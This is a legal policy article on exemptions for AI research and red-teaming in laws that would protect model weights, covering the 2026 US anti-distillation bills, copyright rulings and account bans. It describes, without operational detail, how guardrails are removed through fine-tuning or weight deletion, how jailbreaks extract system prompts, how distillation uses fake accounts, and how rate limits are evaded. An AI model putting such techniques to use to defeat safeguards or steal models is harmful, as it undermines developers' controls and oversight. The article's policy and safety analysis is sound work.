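# Research and safety-testing exemptions in laws that would protect AI model weights

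## Model weights, the law that protects them now, and what an exemption does

A research exemption is a rule that lets people study, test or reproduce something without the owner's permission that the law would otherwise require. Patent and copyright statutes have long contained such rules. The question of exemptions has come up again with AI because several proposals, including US bills of 2026, would strengthen companies' control over model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, determine what a trained AI model does. A researcher looking for flaws in a model often handles the same weights and sends the same kinds of queries as a competitor who wants to copy it. How much researchers need an exemption depends first on how much the law already forbids, which is less than the companies' licences suggest.

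### Weights and access to them

In a language model from Meta's Llama family, first released in 2023, each artificial neuron does a simple calculation. Liao (廖, 2026), in *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数*, a Chinese law article on model parameters as property, gives the simplified form Y = wX + b, where X is the input, w is a weight and b is another learned number, the bias. Training compares Y with the right answer and repeatedly adjusts billions of these weights and biases to reduce the error. The result is a large file that no person wrote or can read. Separate inference software does the arithmetic. Companies guard the file because anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that software without much trouble, as Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*.

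Meta at first gave Llama's weights only to academics who applied for them. Somebody leaked them in less than a week, and Meta later published the weights of newer versions under a licence. That makes Llama an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. OpenAI keeps the weights behind ChatGPT on its own servers, which makes that model closed-weight. Customers use it through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send inputs to the model and receive its outputs.

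Someone who queries Llama through a hosting company's API has black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. Downloading Llama gives them white-box access, so they can also inspect the weights and the internal computation. Interpretability research, which studies how a model arrives at its outputs, generally needs white-box access. So does an experiment that Henderson and Lemley cite, in which researchers removed a model's safety guardrails by deleting just 3% of its weights. Some companies offer an intermediate form of access by selling fine-tuning, which lets customers alter a closed model's weights without seeing them. Researchers have used fine-tuning to remove the guardrails from a version of ChatGPT for less than a dollar.

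### Copyright and the EU database right

Software companies usually rely on copyright, and Meta tried to do the same with Llama. After the model's weights leaked, Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial copies, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. No court had to decide whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights.

Copyright probably does not protect model weights, because it protects what a human author expresses, and no human chooses the numbers in a weights file. Henderson and Lemley expect US law to treat weights much like model outputs, which the Copyright Office refuses to register when a machine produces them without creative input from a person. The Office's 2023 guidance concerns outputs, and Henderson and Lemley extend its reasoning to weights. However, engineers do choose the data, the architecture and the training settings, and *Training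 Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether those choices make them authors. Copyright also covers compiled software, which is likewise a string of numbers that people cannot read.

The objection that weights are functional is harder to answer. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* cites the EU Court of Justice's ruling in BSA, which denies originality where technical function dictates the expression. A weight can perform its function only by having its particular value. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, a practitioners' guide, calls copyright in weights doubtful and identifies no Court of Justice ruling that establishes it. British law could give a different answer because, unlike EU law, it has a regime for computer-generated works. Patents do not protect weights on their own, which are abstract mathematics, though weights may form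 part of a patentable technical invention.

Other people's copyright can still apply to a weights file. In November 2025 a Munich court held in GEMA v OpenAI that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters were reproductions of those lyrics. Songwriters may therefore have a claim over the weights even though the developer has none. An exemption from the developer's right would not remove that claim, so a drafter who wants to protect researchers from it has to provide for that separately.

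In the EU, the sui generis database right might also protect weights. This exclusive right covers only databases and is separate from copyright and patent law. Directive 96/9 gives the maker of a database 15 years of control over the extraction and reuse of a substantial part of it, if the maker is based in the EU and has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. A weights file must first count as a database, meaning a collection of independent items that users can access individually. Wolters Kluwer argues that it can, because a simple search finds any single number in the file and because the Court of Justice read the definition broadly in Verlag Esterbauer, accepting that a topographical map could qualify.

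The main difficulty is the investment requirement. In British Horseracing Board v William Hill, the court counted money spent on seeking out and collecting existing material, but not money spent on creating it. Training looks very much like creating. Wolters Kluwer replies that the numbers already exist, in the abstract and in the training data, so training merely collects and organises them. But every fixture list also consists of names and numbers that existed beforehand, so by this reasoning the court would have had nothing to exclude. A better version of the argument treats training as a costly structuring of the dataset, and so as investment in its presentation. But nobody can read the dataset off the weights, so it is odd to call them a presentation of it. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not help a US company such as Meta.

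### Trade secrets, contracts and computer-misuse law

In practice, according to Chambers, protection in the EU may rest mainly on trade secrets and contract. Information qualifies under the EU Trade Secrets Directive if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 sets a similar test. Closed weights on a well-guarded server easily qualify under either law, but weights their owner has published do not, because they are no longer secret.

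Trade-secret law also permits some ways of discovering a secret. The US Act excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation from its definition of improper means. Article 3 of the EU Directive makes it lawful to acquire a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is available to the public, or one that the person lawfully possesses, if she has no valid legal duty to limit what she acquires. A researcher who buys a phone, finds a model inside one of its apps and works out the weights has a good defence under trade-secret law. Under the Directive, however, a licence term may remove that defence by imposing such a duty.

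Liao thinks the freedom to reverse engineer no longer makes sense for weights. Liao argues that the law could tolerate reverse engineering because it was expensive. An engineer had to take the product apart, understand it and rebuild it, and those costs gave the original developer a head start. Someone who extracts weights doesn't need to understand them, because the file is already the finished product. Liao compares an estimated $8.51 million for training GPT-3.5 with less than $2,000 for stealing its complete parameter matrix. The second figure, from *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, is misleading because it covers only one matrix in the model's last layer, not the whole model. The cost argument is much stronger for weights that a company ships inside an app, where a successful extraction yields the whole model.

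Contracts cover some of what secrecy misses. Google's terms for Gemini, for instance, forbid customers from trying to extract the parameter weights. It is uncertain whether US courts would enforce such terms, and they bind only those who agreed to them, not a third party who gets a model or its outputs from someone else. IP rights, by contrast, "operate against the world," as Henderson and Lemley write.

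Computer-misuse statutes protect machines rather than information. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation, so it covers a thief who breaks into a company's servers and copies the weights, but not someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. It is less clear whether the Act covers a customer who logs in properly and then breaks the terms, but the Supreme Court held in Van Buren v. United States (2021) that a person entitled to obtain information does not violate the Act merely by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley expect the Act to give model creators limited recourse. They expect the same of section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, because nobody has to bypass a lock to get published weights.

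### The Douyin case

A Chinese court has found another basis for protection. In June 2020 Douyin, the company behind the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched a filter that turns a user's face into a manga character in real time. Douyin had trained the filter's model on characters that artists drew by hand and corresponding real-life images. Seven weeks later a company called Yiruike added a very similar filter to its app, B612. Douyin sued for more than 5 million yuan.

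The courts had no direct proof of copying, so they inferred it. Yiruike had the opportunity to access the model. Technical experts found the two models highly similar in structure and convolutional-layer data, and the pictures they produced had the same flaws. Yiruike said that an outside contractor had developed its filter independently, but it never produced adequate evidence of that. The trial court awarded 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, and the Beijing Intellectual Property Court dismissed the appeal on 31 March 2025.

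Both courts relied on unfair-competition law. According to the Supreme People's Court's summary of the case, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), Douyin had invested heavily in the model, whose structure and parameters brought it users and revenue. This gave Douyin a competitive interest under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause on business conduct. By using the structure and parameters directly, Yiruike had avoided the cost of training, drawn users away from Douyin and violated accepted business ethics.

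The published accounts of the ruling do not fully support the headline of an earlier report, National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), which added that copyright law does not protect AI models. Douyin had also pleaded copyright, and the trial court dismissed its remaining claims, according to 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室's *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook on technology law from a Beijing party office. But neither the casebook nor the Supreme People's Court's summary gives any reasoning on copyright, and Liao complains that the judgment never properly considered the specialised intellectual-property statutes. The case is good authority that a competitor who takes a model wholesale can lose in China, but it gives little guidance on whether weights are copyrightable.

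The ruling's implications for researchers are less clear. Article 2 is about competition, so it may not cover a university lab that extracts weights to study them. Yet the court treated use without permission as a breach of business ethics, and Liao objects that this comes close to an absolute right, with no time limit and no exceptions. Yiruike may have extracted the weights from an app that anyone could lawfully download, which would normally count as legitimate reverse engineering in a software copyright case. The Beijing casebook itself warns that unfair-competition law is not a universal remedy, and says that courts should accept "reasonable similarity" that results from publicly available research, lawful improvement or substantial functional difference. A defendant could cite that passage, but it is non-binding commentary.

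The court also mistakenly listed the number of channels, the size of the convolution kernel and the stride as "parameters". Liao observes that these are hyperparameters, which engineers set before training and the model does not learn. A statute with an equally loose definition would give owners control over ordinary design choices that any other laboratory might make.

### What an exclusive right would change

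Liao would replace this improvised protection with a statute that gives developers a 10-year exclusive right in their parameters. An exclusive right lets its holder stop everyone else from doing listed acts with a thing, whether or not they signed a contract. For example, a graduate student might get a copy of Llama from a colleague and never accept Meta's licence. Today the licence does not bind her, the weights are no longer secret, the copyright is doubtful, and she has not broken into anyone's computer. Under an exclusive right that covers copying and use, she would infringe as soon as she ran the model, because running it means loading a copy of its weights into memory. She would infringe even if she only wanted to test the model, unless the statute exempted testing.

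Closed models raise the same problem. Liao's proposed right would prohibit working out a model's weights from its outputs, even by someone with lawful access to the model. A security researcher testing whether an API leaks the model's parameters would therefore infringe if the test recovered them. To address this, Liao would permit reverse engineering for research, evaluation and safety assessment, but forbid it for other purposes.

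The EU Software Directive allows lawful users, on certain conditions, to observe, study and test software, and to decompile it when necessary for interoperability. These permissions are exceptions to copyright in computer programs, so if legislators protect weights under a separate right, researchers will have only the permissions in the new statute.

Legislators can help researchers in three ways, which people often confuse. One is an exemption, which makes an otherwise forbidden act lawful for a stated purpose. A student who copies weights for that purpose infringes nothing and needs nobody's consent, but she still has to get access to the weights some other way.

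A safe harbour is a promise or rule that people who meet set conditions will not face a lawsuit, a prosecution or the loss of their accounts. A company can offer one, or a legislature can write one into law. Either way, the prohibition itself stays in place.

An access duty requires the owner to let others examine the model. If the owner keeps the weights on its own servers and doesn't want to show them, an outsider who needs white-box access has to ask for such a duty.

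## What the current bills and proposals say about research

The two main US bills on extracting capabilities from AI models would punish foreigners who use American models to build their own. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in April 2026. Four senators followed in August with the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act (S. 5252), which repeats most of the House bill's wording. Under either bill, the government would investigate, publish a list of offenders and decide on sanctions. Neither bill would create an exclusive right in model weights or give companies a new right to sue.

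The bills target distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers use the technique routinely and lawfully. Policymakers in Washington worry that Chinese companies are using fake accounts to distill American models. One case that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 involved about 24,000 such accounts. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the House bill, argues that distillation also gives China a way around export controls on AI chips. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the White House's science and technology office issued a memorandum on foreign distillation, NSTM-4, on 23 April, the day after the House bill cleared committee. *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, called on the White House to state which legal powers agencies would use against the distillers, and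 the bills would supply some such powers.

### What counts as an attack

Both bills depend on the term "model extraction attack", which means extracting the capabilities of a closed-source model without authorisation in order "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". A model is closed-source if its weights are closed, as ChatGPT's are, and its owner's terms of use govern it. The owner must also be American. The bills therefore don't cover Llama's downloadable weights or white-box research on them.

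The purpose requirement protects more research than anything else in either bill. Red teaming, which means attacking a model to find out how it fails, does not normally produce another model. A red team that got bomb-making instructions from a company's chatbot would not commit a model extraction attack, even if it broke all of the company's terms. Nor would a security researcher who tests whether an API leaks weights, as long as she doesn't use what she finds to build something. The company could close her account or sue her for breach of contract, but she would not be an attacker under these bills.

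This protection doesn't cover research that involves training. For example, researchers can build a safety classifier, a model that flags dangerous requests or answers, by collecting a large model's answers, labeling them and training on them. That is plainly developing and training another AI model, even if the new model doesn't compete with the old one. Automated red teaming can have the same problem if the testers train an attacking model on the target's responses. Academic reproduction is even less protected, since "replicate" is the first verb on the list.

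Purpose alone does not make an attack. The person must also do at least one of the following:

- get around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

Evading controls and faking credentials are roughly what most people would call theft. Breaking a contract term is different, because a customer can do it while logging in under her own name and paying her bill. Either bill would cover her whether or not a court would enforce the term.

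Whether a federal sanctions law covers a project therefore depends largely on how the company words its terms of service. Training a safety classifier that doesn't compete with the company's models probably doesn't break terms that forbid only training competing models, but it does break terms that forbid training any model. A company that dislikes a foreign laboratory's project could bring it within the law by editing its terms.

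The two definitions also differ in small ways. The House bill counts terms set by an "authorized provider", which could include a cloud company that resells access, while the Senate bill counts only the owner's terms. The House definition refers to "querying", so it may not cover a thief who copies the weights file directly. The Senate drafters replaced that word with "extraction", which probably covers direct copying.

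Distillers rarely disclose their purpose, so both bills let officials infer it from circumstances such as the volume, structure and timing of the queries, their concentration on specific capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and any correlation with the development of another model. A thorough safety evaluation can look much the same, because it may involve thousands of structured prompts about a single capability, sent from several accounts. In a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". A red team that did not train a model should be safe, but it might have to convince officials that it trained nothing, and neither bill sets out how.

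Both bills also exclude model training that complies with the owner's terms, has the owner's express authorisation, or falls "within a permitted exception". Researchers who have permission hardly need the exclusion, because the definition covers only unauthorised extraction. Neither bill defines "permitted exception" or directs an agency to write exceptions. The phrase could mean an exception that the owner permits, such as a special programme for researchers, which would add almost nothing. It could also mean an exception in another law, such as fair use in copyright. Courts usually try to give every phrase some effect, which favours the second reading, but the surrounding words all concern the owner's consent, which favours the first. Researchers would be unwise to rely on the phrase as it stands, but drafters could help research considerably by defining it.

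### A Canadian university laboratory

Suppose a university laboratory in Montreal wants to build a classifier that detects dangerous medical advice from chatbots. It buys ordinary API access, under its own name, to an American company's closed model and collects 200,000 answers. Doctors label the answers, and the laboratory trains the classifier on them and releases it for free. The company's terms forbid using outputs to train any other model.

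The laboratory's best defence is that it took answers, not "capabilities". Neither bill defines "capabilities", but the opening statements of both describe them as weights, architectures and other technical characteristics. However, distillation also works by collecting answers, so a reading narrow enough to clear the laboratory could also clear the Chinese companies. Officials would probably reject that reading for this reason.

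If they did, the laboratory would have few arguments left. Its classifier is another AI model, and the laboratory trained it without permission, breaking a term that specifically forbade doing so. Both bills cover any foreign person, from any country, who conducts or attempts a model extraction attack, so the laboratory would be covered even though Canada is not a "country of concern", a category that includes China and Russia. The government could name both the laboratory and the doctoral student who ran the queries on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Neither bill provides for notice or a hearing first.

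If the Montreal laboratory had only counted the dangerous answers and published the rate, it would not have trained anything or committed an attack. Neither bill would cover a Boston laboratory that did everything the Montreal one did, because an American university is not a foreign person. A Canadian student working in Boston would be a US person under the Senate bill, which includes anyone located in the United States, but the House bill uses the term without defining it.

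### Sanctions

The two bills would have considerably different consequences for the Montreal laboratory, though both involve the Entity List and blocking sanctions. The Entity List is a Commerce Department list of foreign parties that American exporters generally cannot supply without a licence. Blocking sanctions freeze a party's American property and bar Americans from dealing in it.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
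|---|---|---|
| Public list of attackers | Mandatory, online for up to five years | Mandatory, with no time limit |
| Entity List | A committee of agencies votes on whether to add the entity | Commerce must add the entity |
| Attacks before the first government assessment | Do not count towards the Entity List vote | Count |
| Blocking sanctions | The President may impose them | The President must impose them |
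| Waiver | None | The President may waive the penalties after certifying to Congress that this is in the national interest |

Under the House bill, a university laboratory on the public list would face further penalties only if the government decided it deserved them. The Senate bill would make penalties automatic once officials had identified the laboratory as an attacker. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), a press release from Senator Bill Hagerty's office, describes a bill that would "authorize" sanctions, but the bill's text uses "shall", which makes them mandatory. To spare the laboratory, the President would have to send Congress a written certification and a report, so officials who thought the penalties unreasonable would do better not to identify it as an attacker.

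The sanctions would affect Americans too. If the President froze the laboratory's property, a US university that shared a grant with it could no longer pay the laboratory. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an estimate of the House bill's costs, predicts that very few additional people and entities would face penalties, which is a good reason not to expect dozens of universities to be listed. But the estimate concerns the bill with discretionary sanctions, and a laboratory planning a project has to consider what the law would let officials do as well as what they are likely to do.

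Both bills exempt food, medicine, humanitarian aid and authorised US intelligence work from the blocking sanctions, but neither exempts research. The drafters did protect services that disguise users' locations so that people in countries of concern can reach the internet for free expression. That activity alone does not make a service a "fraudulent account network provider". A clause for researchers could take the same form, so that breaking a term of use to train a safety classifier would not by itself make a laboratory an attacker, but using stolen credentials still could.

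### Where the bills stand

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to none on 22 April, according to its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The only change it adopted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), moved the public list and several other duties from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The definition of an attack, the exclusion and the discretionary sanctions did not change. Huizenga offered the amended text again in June as an addition to a larger bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), with the same research wording.

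H.R. 8283 had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the federal government to pass it. The official listing for S. 5252 shows no action since 5 August, when the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Banking Committee. In October, lawmakers from both parties proposed a different approach, federal guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

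### The call for safe harbours

The most specific published criticism of the House bill is in Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation. It calls for Congress to pass the bill with amendments, including one that would add statutory safe harbours for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing. Maldonado's earlier piece, *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, warned that careless drafting could criminalise standard academic benchmarking. That worry seems overstated for the House bill, because benchmarking alone does not train a model and the bill's direct consequences for an attacker are listing and sanctions, not prosecution. The risk to benchmarkers is that officials could misread their query logs.

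Another of Maldonado's amendments would probably do more for research than the safe harbours. Maldonado would stop sanctions from depending on terms of service, because these are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. The bill would instead cover intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract capabilities. The Montreal laboratory used its real name, so it would fall outside the bill without needing an exemption. A safe harbour would still matter to a researcher who opens an account under a false name because the company has banned her. But its protection would depend on the definitions of academic research and legitimate security testing, which Maldonado does not provide.

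Maldonado also objects that the public list would probably rest on what AI companies tell the government, and proposes a public summary of the evidence for each listing. This matters for researchers because the company that holds the query logs may also be the subject of an unflattering study. Both bills bar officials from publishing a company's confidential information without its permission, so a listed laboratory might never see the evidence against it.

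The sponsors address research in the opening section of each bill, which describes training that follows the owner's terms as "a legitimate research method" and as fundamentally distinct from an attack. Hagerty's press release does not mention research. The bills' description is true, but it covers only research that the owner has already allowed. An exemption matters to people whose research the owner has not allowed and may not want.

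There is still a case for letting the owner decide. If academic research were exempt, a Chinese AI company could run its queries through a friendly university, and US officials would struggle to find out what happened to the outputs. Officials could easily check whether the owner had given permission. This is a strong argument for keeping fake accounts within the definition, but a much weaker one for keeping the rule on breach of terms, because a company running thousands of fake accounts commits an attack under the other rules anyway. Congress could drop breach of terms, or exempt research from it, and still punish the campaigns that prompted the bills.

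### Research exceptions in proposals for a new right

Liao's proposed right in model parameters takes the opposite approach to the bills. It would permit reverse engineering for research, evaluation and safety assessment, so whether the work is allowed would depend on the researcher's purpose and not on the owner's consent. Including "evaluation" is useful because a company or an auditor may test a model without doing anything a court would call research.

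An exception that covered only reverse engineering would not help a graduate student who gets a copy of Llama from a colleague. She already has the weights, and she needs permission to copy and run the file.

If the EU database right already protects weights, as Wolters Kluwer argues, its research exception would apply to them too. Article 9 of Directive 96/9 allows member states to let lawful users of a public database extract a substantial part of it for scientific research, as long as they name the source and a non-commercial purpose justifies the extraction. The exception covers copying, which Liao's wording may not, but each country can choose whether to adopt it, and it excludes companies that test models for profit. It might not cover the student either, because someone who never accepted Meta's licence may not be a lawful user.

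None of this wording would work unchanged in the US bills. A right in weights restricts copying, running and recovering them, whereas the bills penalise training on outputs. The Montreal laboratory never had the American company's weights and did not try to recover them, so permission to reverse engineer them would not help it. It would need a clause allowing it to train a classifier on the model's answers.

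## Cases in which owners obstructed independent testing

AI companies have obstructed independent testing mainly by closing researchers' accounts, which they can do without owning any intellectual property. Companies in other industries have used copyright threats, contract claims and trade secrets. The method matters to drafters because an exemption from a new right in weights would remove only the obstacles that right creates.

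### A copyright threat over music watermarks

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and electronics companies, invited the public to break the watermarks it planned to hide in digital music. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and several colleagues took up the challenge and found ways to defeat the watermarks. The team gave up the prize money, which required a confidentiality agreement, and planned to present a paper at a workshop in Pittsburgh in April 2001.

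Shortly before the workshop, an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America wrote to Felten on the Initiative's behalf, warning that publication could expose the team to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the statute that created section 1201. The team withdrew the paper. In June Felten and his co-authors asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that they could publish. The industry groups said they had never intended to sue, and the team presented the paper at another conference in August. The court dismissed the case that November because it saw no live dispute.

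One letter delayed the paper by about four months, and no judge decided whether the threat had any legal basis. The Initiative had invited people to attack the watermarks, but it objected to Felten telling others how he had done it. An exemption that covered testing but not publication would not have addressed that objection.

### Platform terms

Facebook used its contract terms against researchers at New York University. The researchers had built a browser extension, Ad Observer, that sent them copies of the political ads Facebook showed to volunteers. They published the results in a database called the Ad Observatory. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that they stop, because its terms forbade automated collection. They continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project, which also ended the researchers' access to Facebook's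 own tools for studying ads and posts.

Facebook justified closing the researchers' accounts by citing its privacy obligations under a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. A senior official at the Commission replied in an open letter that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook never sued the researchers and did not need to, since it could close their accounts without anyone else's agreement.

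AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, ended its study of Instagram in July 2021 without having lost an account. Its volunteers had installed an extension that recorded which posts Instagram placed in their feeds. In May, Facebook, which owns Instagram, had told the group that the project broke its terms, and AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action. Facebook denied having threatened to sue. Even if it had made no threat, a small organisation could not easily afford to risk a lawsuit from a company of Facebook's size.

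In July 2023, X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published reports accusing X of leaving hateful posts online. In a federal court in California, X claimed that the Center had broken its terms by scraping the site and had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by using someone else's login to a service that held X's data. X sought compensation for advertising it had lost after the reports came out. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X was trying to punish the Center for its speech. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

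These researchers studied what the platforms showed to users, much as a black-box tester studies a model's answers. None of them copied a platform's software. An exemption from an intellectual property right would not have helped them, because neither Facebook nor X relied on such a right.

### Trade secrets in criminal trials

Some criminal defendants have had to go to court to seek access to the software that prosecutors use against them. TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program, estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Martell Chubbs, charged in California with a 1977 murder, asked for its source code so that his experts could check it. The trial judge ordered disclosure, but an appeal court reversed the order in 2015, finding that Chubbs had not shown enough need for the code to override the company's trade secret protection. In State v. Pickett in 2021, however,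 a New Jersey appeal court ordered access for the defence under a protective order.

Chubbs already had the program's output, which was the evidence against him. He needed something closer to white-box access, but only the company had copies of the code. An exemption would have made it lawful for his experts to study a copy, but they had no way of getting one. Only a duty to provide access, which the New Jersey court in effect imposed, solves that problem, and the same is true for an auditor who wants to inspect the weights of a closed model.

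### Account suspensions at AI companies

In the best-documented suspension by an AI company, Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he first reported that its image generator could produce close copies of frames from well-known films. Southen opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those as well and kept the subscription fees. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the results in an article in January 2024.

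Midjourney also changed its terms to forbid users from trying to violate other people's intellectual property, under threat of a permanent ban or legal action. Elsewhere in the terms, it warned anyone whose knowing infringement cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." The intellectual property belonged to film studios, and Midjourney was enforcing its own contract.

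Southen also co-wrote the main study of these practices, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024), which compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The terms of most leading systems prohibited jailbreaking, or wording a prompt so that a model gives an answer its developer has tried to block. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their usage policies. The study found an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, but not at the other four.

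Some of these companies had already promised not to pursue good-faith security researchers, but the promises mostly covered traditional security problems, such as a flaw that lets someone into another customer's account. They did not protect a researcher who got a chatbot to produce hate speech. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, so a researcher who displeased either company could lose its protection.

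Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check whether each suspension was unreasonable. The cases also do not provide enough information to calculate a suspension rate. The paper describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Its account of researchers' fears comes from informal conversations among Longpre, his coauthors and their colleagues. Those conversations left out people who had been too worried to start research, so the account may understate how many projects never happened.

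A company also has a reason to suspend an account before asking questions because, until someone explains, a red team asking for bomb-making instructions looks the same as a customer who wants to make a bomb. That justifies a quick suspension, but not refusing to hear an appeal.

In an open letter that accompanied the paper in March 2024, hundreds of researchers and others asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. OpenAI had already read an early draft of the paper and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the paper found the scope of both phrases unclear.

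*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems. It also proposed that companies run disclosure programmes that cover more than security and protect the people who report flaws through them. It called for a shared system to pass each report to every developer affected. This would help because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

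### The petition for AI trustworthiness research

Some of the same researchers sought legal protection from the US Copyright Office. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office. Applicants must prove that the ban on circumvention is hindering lawful uses or probably will hinder them.

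In 2023 a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption to study racial, gender and other biases in generative AI models. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains the Register's recommendations, records that others made most of the arguments. They included the Hacking Policy Council, the security company HackerOne and a group of academics, several of whom co-wrote the safe-harbour paper. They asked for a broader exemption for "trustworthiness" research, which would cover discrimination, copyright infringement and sexual imagery as well as bias.

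The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of such research. An association of app developers, two bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a group representing the entertainment industry opposed the exemption. The disc licensors feared that people would use it to break into any Blu-ray player that contained AI. No AI developer filed an opposition in its own name.

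The supporters' evidence was about hosted services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. One study they cited, *Masterkey*, tested jailbreak prompts on several chatbots but left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. They also cited the bans imposed on Southen. The academics said that the risk of losing an account could by itself deter researchers, and that possible liability under section 1201 added to the deterrent.

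The Register narrowed the request to generative AI systems that companies host online, because nobody had shown that section 1201 hindered research on anything else. Supporters of the request had mentioned work on Llama 2, but according to their main study, researchers liked Llama because they could download it and test it without the risk of losing an account.

She called the research valuable and thought that, if it did involve copying protected programs, all four factors in the US fair-use test would favour the researchers. But in October 2024 she recommended refusing the exemption because section 1201 was not what prevented their work. A company that dislikes a study can close the researcher's account whether or not the law forbids circumvention. She cited the safe-harbour paper's own concession that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

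The Register also thought that the researchers' methods were probably not circumvention at all. Her reasons differed from method to method:

| Method | Why it probably was not circumvention |
|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban, or using a colleague's | The researcher enters valid credentials, and most district courts have held that this bypasses nothing |
| Spacing out queries to avoid a rate limit | This complies with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it |
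| Switching IP addresses to avoid a rate limit | A limit that leaves other routes open does not effectively control access |
| Writing jailbreak prompts | The system processes them like any other prompt |
| Fine-tuning a model until its safety training weakens | Harmless fine-tuning can weaken it too, so the training is unlikely to be an effective lock |

She stressed that she was not approving of any of this, and that breaking into a login system could well violate section 1201. She had little evidence on some points, including IP addresses. Her view does not bind courts, but a developer suing over a jailbreak prompt would have to explain why she was wrong.

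The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. Companies often put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's input. NTIA argued that a researcher who uses a jailbreak to extract those instructions has bypassed a technical measure protecting a copyrighted text. This example is stronger than most because the researcher obtains a text that the company meant to keep hidden. The Register still thought it unlikely that the kinds of jailbreak prompts described to her would count as bypassing such a measure.

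NTIA also answered the point about accounts, arguing that a researcher might accept the risk of a ban but not the risk of liability under federal law, so removing the liability could still help her. This argument is good in principle, but the supporters had not identified any project that someone abandoned because of section 1201. The Register pointed to several studies that had tested ChatGPT and similar services without apparent trouble.

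She also objected that exempting conduct that is already lawful may suggest that the same conduct is unlawful for everyone the exemption leaves out. If the Office had exempted jailbreak prompts for trustworthiness research, a company could have argued that a journalist who wrote the same prompts was breaking the law. A statute can reduce this risk by stating that the exemption does not imply any prohibition.

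The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) announced that the Librarian had adopted all the Register's recommendations. Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, denied that refusing the proposed exemption for AI security research was a judgment on the research, and said the request "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited the researchers to return in the next round with better evidence.

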